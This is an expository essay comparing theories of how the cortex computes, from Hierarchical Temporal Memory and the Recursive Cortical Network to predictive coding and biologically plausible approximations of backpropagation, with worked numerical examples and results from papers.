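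George and Hawkins (2009), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits*, tried to identify which cells in the cortex could perform these calculations. Their model, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, is a tree of units that all use the same learning and inference algorithm. Each unit stores patterns of inputs that occur together, then stores sequences of those patterns. The patterns in a higher unit are combinations of sequences from the units below, so higher levels cover larger areas and longer stretches of time.

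To recognise a sequence, a unit updates its support for each state s at every time step:

support now(s) = evidence now(s) × Σ P(s follows r) × support before(r), summed over the earlier states r.

A cell that did this would need an input from below, weighted sideways inputs from cells representing earlier states, and some way of multiplying the two. George and Hawkins proposed that pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3, which have long sideways connections, do this. They cite an experiment in which vertical and sideways inputs arriving together produced a larger response than the sum of their separate effects. Multiplication would produce roughly this result, but so could other processes in a neuron.

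They chose layer 4 to detect patterns because it receives the main input and little feedback. They assigned layer 5 to compute beliefs because its cells project to regions that control movement, and an animal should act on its best overall estimate. Layer 6, a main source of feedback, would compute the expectations sent to lower areas.

The learning method was much cruder than the inference. The program stored a random selection of its input patterns, recorded how often each followed another, and divided the resulting table into groups. George and Hawkins had no good rule for how many patterns to store.

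The program still worked to some extent on distorted and noisy line drawings of 48 kinds of object. A version that learned sequences only at the bottom level recognised 49 per cent of the drawings, and one that also learned them at higher levels recognised 72 per cent. A simple program that picked the most similar training image recognised 35 per cent. On Caltech-101, a standard set of photographs, the model reached 62 per cent with 30 training images, but George and Hawkins doubted that results on this benchmark showed much about general ability.

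### The Recursive Cortical Network

George later co-founded Vicarious, a company that set out to build AI using clues from the brain. His group there published the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) in 2017 in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. RCN keeps the hierarchy but replaces the simple tree with a denser network that can represent several overlapping objects at once. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) describes how RCN works.

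A feature in the RCN is a variable that is either on or off and represents part of an object, such as a corner of a square. Each corner consists of shorter line segments. A pool is a set of versions of a feature, such as the same segment in several nearby positions, and when the pool is on, exactly one version is active. Pools let the model recognise a square whose sides have shifted a little. With pools alone, the model would also accept a square whose sides had shifted apart, so lateral links between neighbouring pools favour versions that form a continuous contour.

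A separate part of the model represents surfaces as colour and texture that vary smoothly except where a contour interrupts them. Because shape and surface are separate, the RCN can recognise a familiar shape in a colour or texture that the shape never had in training.

Inference starts with a fast forward pass that finds features likely to be present. A backward pass then starts from the most active objects and works out which parts of the image belong to them. Both passes are needed because several features can account for the same pixels. Suppose feature *a* turns on pixels 1 and 2, *b* turns on pixels 1, 2 and 3, and *c* turns on pixels 2 and 3. If all three pixels are on, the forward pass supports *a*, *b* and *c* alike. Each feature then sends a message down that it is on, and the links divide the evidence among them. Since *b* can account for all three pixels by itself, *a* and *c*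 lose their support and switch off, an effect called explaining away. A small disturbance can tip the network into the other solution, with *a* and *c* on and *b* off, much as people flip between two readings of an ambiguous picture.

The RCN learns its contour features, lateral links and surface model settings by approximate maximum likelihood, which means finding those that make the training images as probable as possible. Its designers supplied the rest, including the division into features and pools and the separation of shape from surface.

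The group tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to tell people from programs. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports these results for a single model:

| CAPTCHA style | Solved |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

A CAPTCHA scheme is considered useless once a program can solve 1 per cent of its puzzles. A version of the RCN tuned to one style solved up to 90 per cent. The RCN kept working when the researchers spread the letters further apart, while a deep network trained on CAPTCHAs did badly after small changes in spacing. By then many websites had already switched to images or mouse movements, according to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*.

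The RCN beat deep networks on a benchmark of text in everyday scenes, using a 300th of the training data. The difference is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of message passing. Vicarious stresses that the RCN starts with "scaffolding", its built-in assumptions about contours, surfaces and objects. Letters suit a model of contours very well. A fair test of the algorithm would compare the RCN with a deep network that had the same assumptions built in.

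Like human vision, the RCN recognises an object more easily when something covers part of it than when the same part has been erased. A covering object explains why the part is missing, so its absence isn't evidence against the hidden object. In the E and F example, an ink blot over the bar's position would make both likelihoods equal and leave the letter at even odds, while clean paper there would count against E.

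### Two maps of the same layers

By 2025 George was at Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic had bought Vicarious's business. His 2025 paper maps the RCN onto the cortex in far more detail than the 2009 model. The paper treats a narrow column as one variable that is on or off, such as "there is a horizontal edge here". Cells in the column's different layers compute how that variable relates to its neighbours, to larger objects and to smaller parts.

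| Location | George and Hawkins (2009) | George and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Distributes feedback and timing signals | Distributes feedback |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Store sequences and send them upwards | Join up contours, pool features and send the result upwards |
| Layer 4 | Detects patterns in the input | Adds up the evidence for a feature |
| Layer 5 | Computes beliefs, with and without timing | Combines feedback with contours, and computes beliefs |
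| Layer 6 | Sends expectations to lower areas | Sends expectations to lower areas |
| Thalamus | Mainly supplies time delays | Carries out explaining away and directs attention |

The later theory suggests why the cortex has two forward routes. The direct route from layers 2 and 3 would give a quick first guess without competition between explanations. The route from layer 5 through the thalamus would be slower, because feedback from layer 6 acts there to reduce the evidence reaching losing explanations. This feedback would work through the thalamic reticular nucleus, a layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus.

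The same circuit accounts for several illusions it was not trained to produce. When shown a Kanizsa figure, the RCN fills in the missing edges, but only after the forward pass has suggested a shape, which fits the delay in the recordings. It also reproduces neon colour spreading, in which a faint colour seems to fill the space inside an illusory outline. *Remembrance of things perceived*, a review from outside the group, also judges that adding the thalamic gates accounts well for some illusions.

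But the table also gives reason for caution. Layers 4 and 6 have roughly the same roles in both versions, because their inputs and outputs allow few alternatives. Layers 2 and 3 changed from storing sequences to joining contours, and the main role of the thalamus changed too. Both versions seemed to fit the anatomy, so the fit is weak evidence for either. George and colleagues accept that some computations could happen in other layers, or in the branches of cells rather than whole cells, and they call their circuit a starting point.

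Some predictions would be harder to adjust. The 2009 theory predicts that one class of cells in layers 2 and 3 receives feedback in layer 1, while another class has branches there but does not connect with the feedback fibres. Both theories predict that many vertical connections within a column form without learning. The 2025 theory also implies that silencing the reticular nucleus should leave competing explanations of an image active for longer.

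### Clones for sequences and maps

The RCN represents a feature with several copies, or clones, that receive the same input from below but have different sideways connections. The idea goes back to the 2009 model, in which one pattern could belong to several sequences.

Suppose a model is trained on the sequences ABC and DBE, which occur equally often. A single state for B doesn't record the preceding letter, so the model predicts C and E with probability 0.5 each. With two clones of that state, A leads to the first B and then to C, while D leads to the second B and then to E, so the prediction is certain. If the first letter is smudged and has a 70 per cent chance of being A, the first clone of B also has probability 0.7, and the model predicts C with that probability.

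A clone-structured graph applies the same idea to places. Two corners of a building may look identical, but a person who has just passed the lift knows which one they are at. If each corner has its own clone, the links between clones form a map, even though no single view is enough to locate the viewer. The model can learn these links from expected counts, as with the bar of the E. It infers which clone was probably active on each visit, then counts the moves from one clone to the next. A designer still has to provide enough clones, because with too few the model merges distinct places.

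George's group used cloned units to model the cognitive maps associated with the hippocampus, a structure next to the neocortex that is important for memory and navigation. The show notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 093 Dileep George* (2020) mention an earlier conversation about this work. The group found clones an efficient way to represent relationships that span long stretches of space or time. The hippocampus is not part of the six-layered neocortex, though, so the model's success supports a theory of the neocortex only indirectly.

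The 2025 theory applies clones to the visual cortex again, where they help a column represent the same edge as part of different contours. George and colleagues connect these clones with the developmental finding that excitatory neurons descended from the same parent cell tend to prefer edges at the same angle, as copies of one feature should. This is suggestive, but related cells might share a preference simply because they share inputs.

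### Loops and missing structure

Belief propagation gives exact answers when the network is a tree, with only one route between any two variables. The cortex is full of loops, and so is the RCN, because its features share parts. In a loop, evidence can return to the variable it came from and be counted again as if it were independent support.

Suppose three variables are joined in a triangle, and each link gives a weight of 0.9 to its two variables agreeing and 0.1 to their disagreeing. One variable receives evidence that it is on with probability 0.7, and the other two receive none. The correct probability that the first variable is on is still 0.7, because the other two add no information. Belief propagation gives 0.90 if the messages circulate until they stop changing.

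Here the loop has inflated the confidence without changing which answer is more likely. That may be good enough for the RCN, which has to find the best interpretation of an image but doesn't need exact probabilities. In bigger networks the best interpretation can also come out wrong, or the messages may never settle. Engineers reduce these problems by choosing the order of the messages and by damping them, so that each message moves only part of the way to its new value at each step. George and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer isn't guaranteed, but belief propagation works well on many problems with loops, including decoding noisy signals. Brains make mistakes too, so an approximate algorithm can still be part of a theory of the cortex.

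Learning the structure of the graph is a more serious problem. The worked example adjusted two probabilities on a link that already existed. It didn't show how a learner would discover that letters and bars are useful variables, or that they should be linked. Even ten variables have 45 possible links between them, and so about 35 trillion possible graphs to search. The RCN avoids most of this search because its designers chose the kinds of variables and how they fit together.

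Vicarious suggests that evolution might have done the same for the cortex. An inborn layout of features, pools and links is compatible with learning from scratch in Byrnes's sense, because the circuit would be useless until experience gave its variables meaning. But contours and surfaces are specific to vision, and a single cortical algorithm would also need variables for grammar, chess and friendship, none of which had a scaffold designed for it. George and colleagues describe the RCN as a model of one visual pathway and expect some of its circuits to be specific to that pathway.

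### Bayesian behaviour and Bayesian mechanisms

Neurons could in principle do the calculations. Rao (2005) showed in simulations that networks of noisy spiking neurons can perform approximate Bayesian inference, with each cell's probability of firing representing the probability of whatever the cell stands for. The networks worked with logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. Rao (2007) reviewed similar circuits built from simpler model neurons. Steimer, Maass and Douglas (2009), in *Belief-propagation in networks of spiking neurons*, found that their networks' results agreed well with belief propagation calculated directly, both for decoding a noisy signal and for interpreting an object's shape and lighting. The researchers designed these networks to do inference, so the results don't show whether neurons in the cortex actually do it.

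Showing that people or animals combine evidence and expectations in the right proportions is also not enough, because one unit of an ordinary deep network can match the E and F calculation exactly. Its two inputs are the log-odds of E from the word, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and from the image, ln(0.34/0.66) = −0.66. With both weights set to 1, the sum is 0.72, which the S-shaped function traditionally used in such units, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns into a probability of 0.67. Backpropagation could find those weights from examples, and the unit would contain no variable for the bar and send no message down.

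A more demanding test is to pose a new question without further training. A graphical model that has learned to name letters can also be used to infer whether the bar is there, even when given that the letter is an F. People do this easily, which is some evidence for some kind of generative model. It doesn't show that they use belief propagation, because a large deep network trained on varied tasks can also answer many questions that did not appear in that form in its training.

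The delayed response to illusory edges is better evidence because it comes from neurons, and it makes a purely one-way account of vision very hard to defend. Yet any theory with useful feedback predicts some delay. Predictive coding, for example, also sends expectations down, but uses them to compute errors. In George's account, feedback can strengthen activity where the image is blank and weaken activity that belongs to losing explanations, but it never simply subtracts the expectation from the input.

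Bayesian theories can also be too flexible, because a theorist with enough freedom to choose the variables and prior probabilities can make almost any behaviour look rational after the fact. George and colleagues raise this danger and argue that a theory becomes testable when it has to solve real tasks and specify the cells involved. The RCN does much better at both than a general claim that the brain is Bayesian. But nobody has yet shown a set of cortical cells whose activity follows the predicted messages as an animal changes its mind about an image, or synapses that change by the expected counts.

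### Mumford, Byrnes and the transformer

David Mumford has since become less sure that the brain needs explicit graphs. In *The Astonishing Convergence of AI and the Human Brain* (2020), he recalls that he and others had long argued that every kind of thinking involves something like the parse tree of a sentence. In transformers, which came later, each word's representation draws on whichever other words are relevant. BERT, a transformer from Google, learned to fill in missing words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. It was not taught grammar, but two researchers could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from BERT's internal numbers with 80 per cent accuracy.

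Mumford concluded that the graph might be only implicit, spread across many numbers, with no unit representing any one part of it. He expects such distributed representations to last, and is somewhat alarmed that they would make future machines very hard to understand. If he is also right about the brain, a theory that assigns one variable to each column is too simple.

He had linked feedback to Bayes's rule decades earlier, and in 2020 he still thought that the cortex must compare memories in higher areas with the signals arriving in lower ones. He suggested that cells in layers 2, 3 and 6 might do this with a calculation something like a transformer's. He thought AI still lacked, among other things, memory at the higher levels and feedback to the lower ones.

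In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), Byrnes accepted that a transformer might learn an implicit version of such a graph, but doubted that this would be enough for AGI. He pictured the cortex as a society of generative models that mostly make predictions about one another. For example, an active "bird" model weakly predicts that the "flying" model is active too. "Purple" and "jar" combine easily because their predictions are compatible. Incompatible models, such as "stationary" and "dancing", compete for dominance in a process that he loosely compared to message passing.

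He gave several reasons why intelligence might need this. A generative model is often simpler than its reverse. For example, it is easy to say what differentiating both sides does to an equation, but hard to look at a theorem and know immediately what the first step of its proof should be. A system with good forward models can try one step after another until something works, and it gets better answers by searching for longer. It can also learn a new concept from a single explanation by assembling models it already has, and use the same models to plan.

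Byrnes guessed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had learned to approximate this process, though only within the range of its training, with each layer performing something like one round of message passing. He labelled the argument "very low confidence" and wrote that he had almost deleted it. In 2023 he added a notice warning readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it.

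One of the limits he predicted clearly no longer applies. He thought a transformer's fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, would cap how long it could deliberate. Current models write out their working before they answer, and each new word involves another pass through all the layers. A 96-layer model that writes 1,000 words of working performs about 96,000 layer computations, and it can write more when a problem is harder.

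He also doubted that a transformer could invent concepts that people were not already using. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics that required ideas not found in any textbook, so this limit no longer holds as he stated it. His narrower claim was that transformers would use a new idea quickly when its explanation was in their context, but would need many examples to learn it permanently in their weights. The mathematical results don't refute this, because writing a good proof doesn't show that a model's weights can absorb a concept from one explanation.

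His remaining prediction was that the imitation would break down in strange ways in unusual cases. This was too vague to score, and he was unsure of it himself. He had set aside GPT-3's lack of images and rewards because developers could add both, and they have since done so.

These developments are evidence against the idea that AGI requires explicit message passing. They are much weaker evidence about the cortex, because a transformer could learn to imitate message passing whether or not the brain uses it.

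## Predictive coding: learning by reducing prediction errors

Predictive coding links graphical models to deep networks. It treats perception as inference in a layered graphical model, where the causes at each level predict the activity at the level below, and its learning can approximate backpropagation. The levels exchange predictions and prediction errors instead of the messages used in belief propagation. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version for the cortex in 1999.

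### Rao and Ballard's model

In this model, feedback fibres carry predictions of the activity in the area below, and feedforward fibres carry the errors, which are the differences between the actual and predicted activity. Each level estimates the causes of its input and adjusts that estimate to reduce the errors from below while keeping it close to the prediction from above.

Rao and Ballard trained a three-level network on small patches of five photographs. Units at the first level came to respond most strongly to edges and bars at particular angles, as many neurons in primary visual cortex do. Units at the second level responded most strongly to combinations of these.

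The network may also explain endstopping, a puzzling property of some neurons in visual cortex. These neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly, or not at all, to a longer one that extends beyond the part of the image they normally respond to. In photographs, a short stretch of edge usually belongs to a longer edge. The second level therefore predicts long bars well, and the first level's error units respond weakly to them. It predicts a short bar by itself poorly, so the error units stay active. Of the 32 error units, 28 showed endstopping, and only five of those 28 still showed it when Rao and Ballard switched off the feedback.

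Endstopping in a real neuron is weak evidence that the neuron signals an error. Rao and Ballard pointed out that their equations can be rewritten so that inhibition between neighbouring cells performs part of the feedback's function.

### One step of inference and learning

The smallest possible network has one hidden cause, x, and one observation, y. The cause has a prior mean, m, and the network predicts that y will be w × x, where w is the connection weight. Two variances, v₁ for the observation and v₂ for the cause, set the expected size of the error in each.

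- Error in the observation: e₁ = (y − wx) / v₁
- Error in the cause: e₂ = (x − m) / v₂
- Energy: F = (y − wx)² / 2v₁ + (x − m)² / 2v₂
- Activity update: x changes in proportion to w × e₁ − e₂
- Weight update: w changes by the learning rate × e₁ × x

Both updates reduce the energy, which is the total squared error after allowing for the variances. The activity changes quickly, and then the weight changes slowly.

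Suppose the observation is 2, the prior mean is 1, the weight is 0.5 and both variances are 1. If x starts at 1, the network predicts 0.5, and the error of 1.5 pushes x upwards. As x rises above the prior mean, the pull back towards the mean grows. The push and pull balance at x = 1.6. There the prediction is 0.8 and the error is 1.2, so the upward push is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and the downward pull is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

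With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight then increases by 0.1 × 1.2 × 1.6 = 0.19, from 0.5 to about 0.69. If the same observation comes again, x settles at 1.61 and the remaining error is only 0.88.

If both kinds of error follow a normal distribution, 1.6 is also the most probable cause according to Bayes's rule. The variances determine how much each source of information counts. If the observation were noisier, with a variance of 4, x would settle at 1.18, much closer to the prior mean.

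A deeper network repeats this arrangement, with each level's estimate serving as the observation for the level above. A unit that predicts many others adds up their errors, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. Every synapse can still learn from the activity at its two ends, which is the theory's main attraction as an account of biology.

*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) presents the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy framework as an extension of Rao and Ballard's model. Free energy is an upper limit on how surprising an input is under the brain's model of the world. When each belief is a single best guess and errors follow the normal distribution, reducing free energy means reducing the energy above. The most useful addition for cortical learning is that the network can also learn the variances of the errors,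 and so how much weight to give each error. Friston's wider principle also covers action and living things in general, but predictive coding could be right about the cortex even if those claims are wrong.

### When the learning matches backpropagation

Rao and Ballard's network learned from images alone. Whittington and Bogacz adapted the method to learn from correct answers, as a child does when learning the sound of a letter, in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (2017). They fixed the input (the letter) at the top of the network and the answer (the sound) at the bottom, so predictions ran from letter to sound. The activity in the levels between them settled before the weights changed.

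When all the variances are 1, the errors in the settled network follow the same layer-by-layer formula as those in backpropagation. The weight changes can still differ, because holding the output at the correct answer shifts the activity of the hidden units.

For example, suppose a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output has an input of 1, both weights equal to 1 and a correct output of 2. Backpropagation leaves the hidden unit at 1 and changes both weights equally. In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit settles at 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, and the second weight changes 1.5 times as much as the first.

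If the output's variance is 100 instead of 1, the answer barely changes the hidden unit's value, which settles at 1.01. The two weight changes are then within about 1 per cent of each other. But the errors are about 50 times smaller than before, so the learning rate has to increase to compensate.

The two methods therefore agree closely when the output's variance is much larger than the others. They also agree when the network's answers are nearly right, because little error then disturbs the hidden units. Whittington and Bogacz tested both settings of the variance on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using two hidden layers of 600 units. Both versions misread 1.7 to 1.8 per cent of new digits, as did a network trained by backpropagation, so this easy task evidently did not require a close match to backpropagation.

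It may not be desirable either. Whittington and Bogacz doubted that neurons could reliably signal such tiny errors with spikes. Setting a large output variance also means assuming that nearly all the randomness in the world enters at the last step, but handwritten letters vary in the length of their strokes as well as the colour of their pixels. In a simpler test, a network with equal variances learned to predict outputs from inputs and inputs from outputs, and was only slightly less accurate than the best method for each. Whittington and Bogacz concluded that the brain is unlikely to implement backpropagation exactly.

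### Prospective configuration

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the shift in hidden activity, which they call prospective configuration, is an advantage. The network first settles into the activity it should have produced, then changes its weights to make that activity more likely next time.

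They illustrate it with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day the bear smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should now expect less sound but just as much smell. But both expectations depend on the same hidden unit, so correcting one can damage the other.

Suppose every weight and both predictions start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. One update gives:

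| | Expected sound | Expected smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| What the bear observed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| After backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the connection from the sight of the river to the hidden unit, which also reduces the expected smell. In the predictive coding network, the hidden unit first settles at 0.67. This lower activity underpredicts the smell, so the network strengthens the smell connection to compensate. Predictive coding corrects the sound more slowly here, but for each unit of correction it reduces the expected smell by only about 30 per cent as much as backpropagation does.

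Song and colleagues found a similar advantage in larger tests. In one, a network switched between two tasks after every four updates. Each task was to sort pictures of five kinds of clothing, and both used the same five output units. A network trained by predictive coding forgot less of the task it wasn't practising, and relearned it faster, than one trained by backpropagation. Predictive coding also did better when the network had to learn from one example at a time, when it had few examples, and when the meanings of the outputs kept changing.

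These networks were small, with 32 units in each hidden layer for most of the clothing tests. Song and colleagues chose this size because large networks get more than 95 per cent of the clothing pictures right whichever rule trains them. Using small networks makes a difference between the rules easier to see, but leaves open whether it matters in a large network. They also tested a bigger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and again found an advantage. To save time, however, they changed its weights at each of 16 steps of settling, so this was not a pure test of settling first.

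They also simulated two experiments on people. In the first, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, the researchers paired the red background with the push that had gone with blue. This changed how people moved the next time they saw blue, as if the push had reminded them of the blue background. The predictive coding network reproduced the effect because the push activated its hidden unit for blue. With backpropagation, that unit stayed inactive and its connections did not change.

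In the second experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was always more likely to give a reward. Brain activity suggested that when a choice went unrewarded, people lowered their estimate of that option's value and raised their estimate of the other's. Again, the predictive coding network reproduced this and the network trained by backpropagation did not.

The experiments are good evidence that people use feedback to infer what situation they are in. They are weaker evidence about how synapses change, because the comparison was with simple one-way networks. Backpropagation can train a network with memory to infer a hidden situation from recent feedback.

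The two main claims for predictive coding are also in tension. It comes closest to backpropagation when the answer barely changes the hidden activity, but the advantages that Song and colleagues report depend on a large change. Backpropagation's success in machines therefore can't simply be counted as evidence for prospective configuration. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* covers both cases by making the strength of the learning signal adjustable, so which case applies to the cortex depends on how strongly feedback changes activity there.

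### How far the networks scale

The main obstacle has been training deep networks. The learning signal fades quickly as it moves away from the fixed ends of the network, so the middle layers hardly learn. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (October 2025) still described training networks of more than ten layers on large datasets, let alone language models, as the main challenge.

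Researchers have extended predictive coding to deeper networks and to harder tasks, but mostly not to both at once. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the signals between layers and trained networks of up to 128 layers on simple classification tasks. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, reached the same depth on images of digits and clothing by sending the output error directly to selected hidden layers. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) used harder images, and reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with networks of more than seven layers.

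In the largest test, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). For each batch of photographs, they nudged the outputs slightly towards the right answers and let the network settle, then nudged them slightly away and let it settle again. They used the difference between the two settled states to update the weights.

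| | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| First guess wrong | 33.81% | 32.35% |
| Right answer not in the top five guesses | 13.23% | 12.20% |
| Training time on one GPU | 18 days | 36 hours |

The accuracy is close, but training took 12 times as long. A version that needed only one settled state per batch took ten days to train and had a top-five error of 14.02 per cent. Settling is slow because the learning signal must travel through the whole network. Kerjan and colleagues used ten rounds of settling for ten layers. They expect better-optimised code to help.

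Neurons all settle at the same time, so a brain wouldn't face this computing load, but its activity would have to settle while the input is still relevant. Song and colleagues assumed that this happens quickly enough. Special hardware might let a machine settle physically too, although Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding networks would suit such hardware.

The ImageNet result shows that predictive coding can work on a fairly large problem, but only in the form that imitates backpropagation. As the nudges get smaller, the weight changes approach those of backpropagation, so the result provides little evidence about whether prospective configuration keeps its advantages on a problem this large. The network's predictions also run from the image to the label, whereas Rao and Ballard's ran towards the senses. Once trained, the network works in a single forward pass.

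The learning rule mattered much less than the measure of error it was used to reduce. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, changing that measure cut the top-five error rate from 56 to 37 per cent with either rule, while switching rules changed it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Do error neurons exist?

Some cortical neurons behave roughly as error cells should. Whittington and Bogacz cite neurons that respond less to repeated stimuli and more to unlikely ones. They also cite neurons in primary visual cortex that respond when what an animal sees differs from what it should expect.

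The theory also requires each error cell to be paired with the cell whose activity it checks, and Whittington and Bogacz knew of no evidence for such pairs. Another problem is that errors can be negative, but a neuron can't have a negative firing rate. It could signal a negative error by firing below its resting rate, but pyramidal cells usually fire too slowly for this to work well. Rao and Ballard suggested separate cells for positive and negative errors, which would avoid the problem but make the circuit more complicated.

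Surprise responses can also arise without error cells. Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, trained a five-layer network on digits paired with right or wrong labels. Its activity fell when the label matched and rose when it didn't, starting in the early layers even though the label entered at the top. They had trained every layer to be quiet for matches and active for mismatches, so the basic response was expected. Still, the result shows that recording the same pattern in the cortex would not be enough to identify an error cell.

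O'Reilly, whose own theory represents errors as changes in the same cells over time, thinks the cortex is too interconnected to keep separate channels for predictions, outcomes and errors. He adds that standard predictive coding sends only errors forward beyond the first level, whereas higher areas of the cortex clearly represent the stimulus itself.

That last point is not decisive, because higher levels in Rao and Ballard's model do represent the stimulus, in the cells that hold their estimates. In the worked example, the cell that settles at 1.6 represents the cause, even though it receives only an error from below. A stronger objection would be evidence that the cells sending signals forward stay just as active when the higher area predicts the stimulus correctly.

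A recent comparison with brain scans also counts against subtraction, though not against prediction. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained networks on video to predict their future input, with each level learning from its own errors. They then compared the networks' responses to 515 photographs with activity in seven regions of people's visual cortex. The main version matched brain activity better than two standard vision networks in 7 of 14 comparisons, and less well in none. Two other versions subtracted the prediction from the input, as Rao and Ballard's model does, and the standard networks matched brain activity better than these in 21 of 28 comparisons. The subtracting versions matched early visual areas well but higher ones much less well.

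Versions of the same network trained with backpropagation also matched the brain well, so the scans are not evidence for a local learning rule over backpropagation. They do suggest that a cortex-like network can learn by prediction even if the signals it passes upwards are not just errors.

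## How the cortex might approximate backpropagation

Predictive coding depends on error cells that nobody has clearly identified. The cortex might also approximate backpropagation without them, by carrying the error signal in, for example, a neuron's outer branches, the pattern of its spikes or the change in its activity over a fraction of a second.

### The chain rule and Crick's objection

Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose units simply add up their weighted inputs. The weights W₀ turn the input x into hidden activity h, and the weights W turn h into the output y. The error e is the correct output minus y. Backpropagation makes two changes:

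- Weights into the output: ΔW = learning rate × e × h
- Weights into the hidden layer: ΔW₀ = learning rate × (W × e) × x, with W × e summed over all the outputs the hidden unit feeds

The second formula comes from the chain rule of calculus. A first-layer weight affects the output only through its hidden unit, so its total effect is the product of the effects at each step. Each extra layer adds another factor.

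Suppose two hidden units, A and B, connect to one output with weights of 2 and −1, and the output is 1 too low. A's share of the error is 2 and B's is −1. The network should therefore strengthen A's input connection and weaken B's by half as much.

The trouble is that the change at B's input depends on the −1, the strength of a different synapse at the far end of B's axon, the fibre that carries its output. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Francis Crick (1989) objected that backpropagation seemed to need information to travel rapidly back along each axon from its synapses. Signals do travel that way, but far too slowly, according to *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016).

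A second set of fibres could carry the errors back instead, but its synapses would have to match the strengths of the forward synapses even as those changed. Cortical neurons connect to each other in both directions more often than expected by chance, but not always, as Whittington and Bogacz (2019) point out in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*.

The cortex would also need a signal that carries the error to each synapse, because a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it. And it would need a way to keep the forward and backward passes separate. A computer stores the activity from the forward pass, then works backwards through it, but neurons receive new input continuously.

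A brain could avoid all this by broadcasting one signal, such as a pulse of dopamine after a success, to every neuron. But the signal would be the same whatever each neuron had contributed. As a network grows, the effects of the other neurons increasingly hide the effect of any single one, and learning slows.

### Random feedback weights

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback weights don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, replaces W in the second formula with fixed random weights, B:

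ΔW₀ = learning rate × (B × e) × x

Feedback alignment works because the forward weights gradually align with the random feedback weights. In the smallest case, the input and the correct output are both 1, the feedback weight B is 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The second forward weight starts negative, so B at first pushes the hidden unit in the wrong direction.

| | First weight | Second weight | Output |
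|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| After one update | 0.61 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| After two updates | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The first update makes the answer slightly worse, but it also makes the hidden unit more active. Because the hidden unit is active and the output is still too low, the next update raises the second weight above zero. From then on, the updates sent through B reduce the error.

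In larger networks, Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the teaching signals from random feedback and those from backpropagation. The angle began at about 90 degrees, where the random signals were no help, and soon shrank, though never to zero. The network trained with random feedback misread 2.1 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 2.4 per cent for backpropagation. When the researchers randomly removed half of the connections in each direction, it still misread only 2.4 per cent.

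These were small networks on an easy task. *Meta-learning biologically plausible plasticity rules with random feedback pathways* notes that the method struggles with deeper networks, small training sets and convolutional layers (the sliding filters common in image recognition). *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* adds that good performance depends mainly on the signs of the feedback weights. A brain's forward and feedback weights might therefore need to match only roughly, but more closely than they do when the feedback weights are fixed and random.

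Feedback weights can also be learned. In the Kolen–Pollack method, the forward and feedback weights of a connection receive the same change at each update, and both decay slightly, so any initial mismatch between them fades. If each update removes 1 per cent of every weight, less than 1 per cent of the mismatch remains after 500 updates. The difficulty is explaining how two separate synapses would receive the same change.

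### Dendrites and bursts

The shape of pyramidal cells suggests how they could keep an error signal separate from their input. Feedforward signals mostly arrive near the cell body, while feedback mostly arrives at the apical tuft, a group of branches near the surface of the cortex. In dendritic theories, the tuft works partly independently of the cell body, so the neuron can respond to its input while the tuft receives the error signal. This lets the forward and backward passes run at the same time.

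*On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) reports simulations in which a synapse updated correctly only when its input and error signals overlapped in time. With a constant input, learning weakened steadily as the error's delay grew. If a stimulus lasts 50 milliseconds and the error arrives 40 milliseconds late, about a fifth of the learning remains. Delays add up over many layers, so this seriously constrains deep networks. Learning became robust when the synapse's learning process lasted 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus, or half a second to five seconds in this example.

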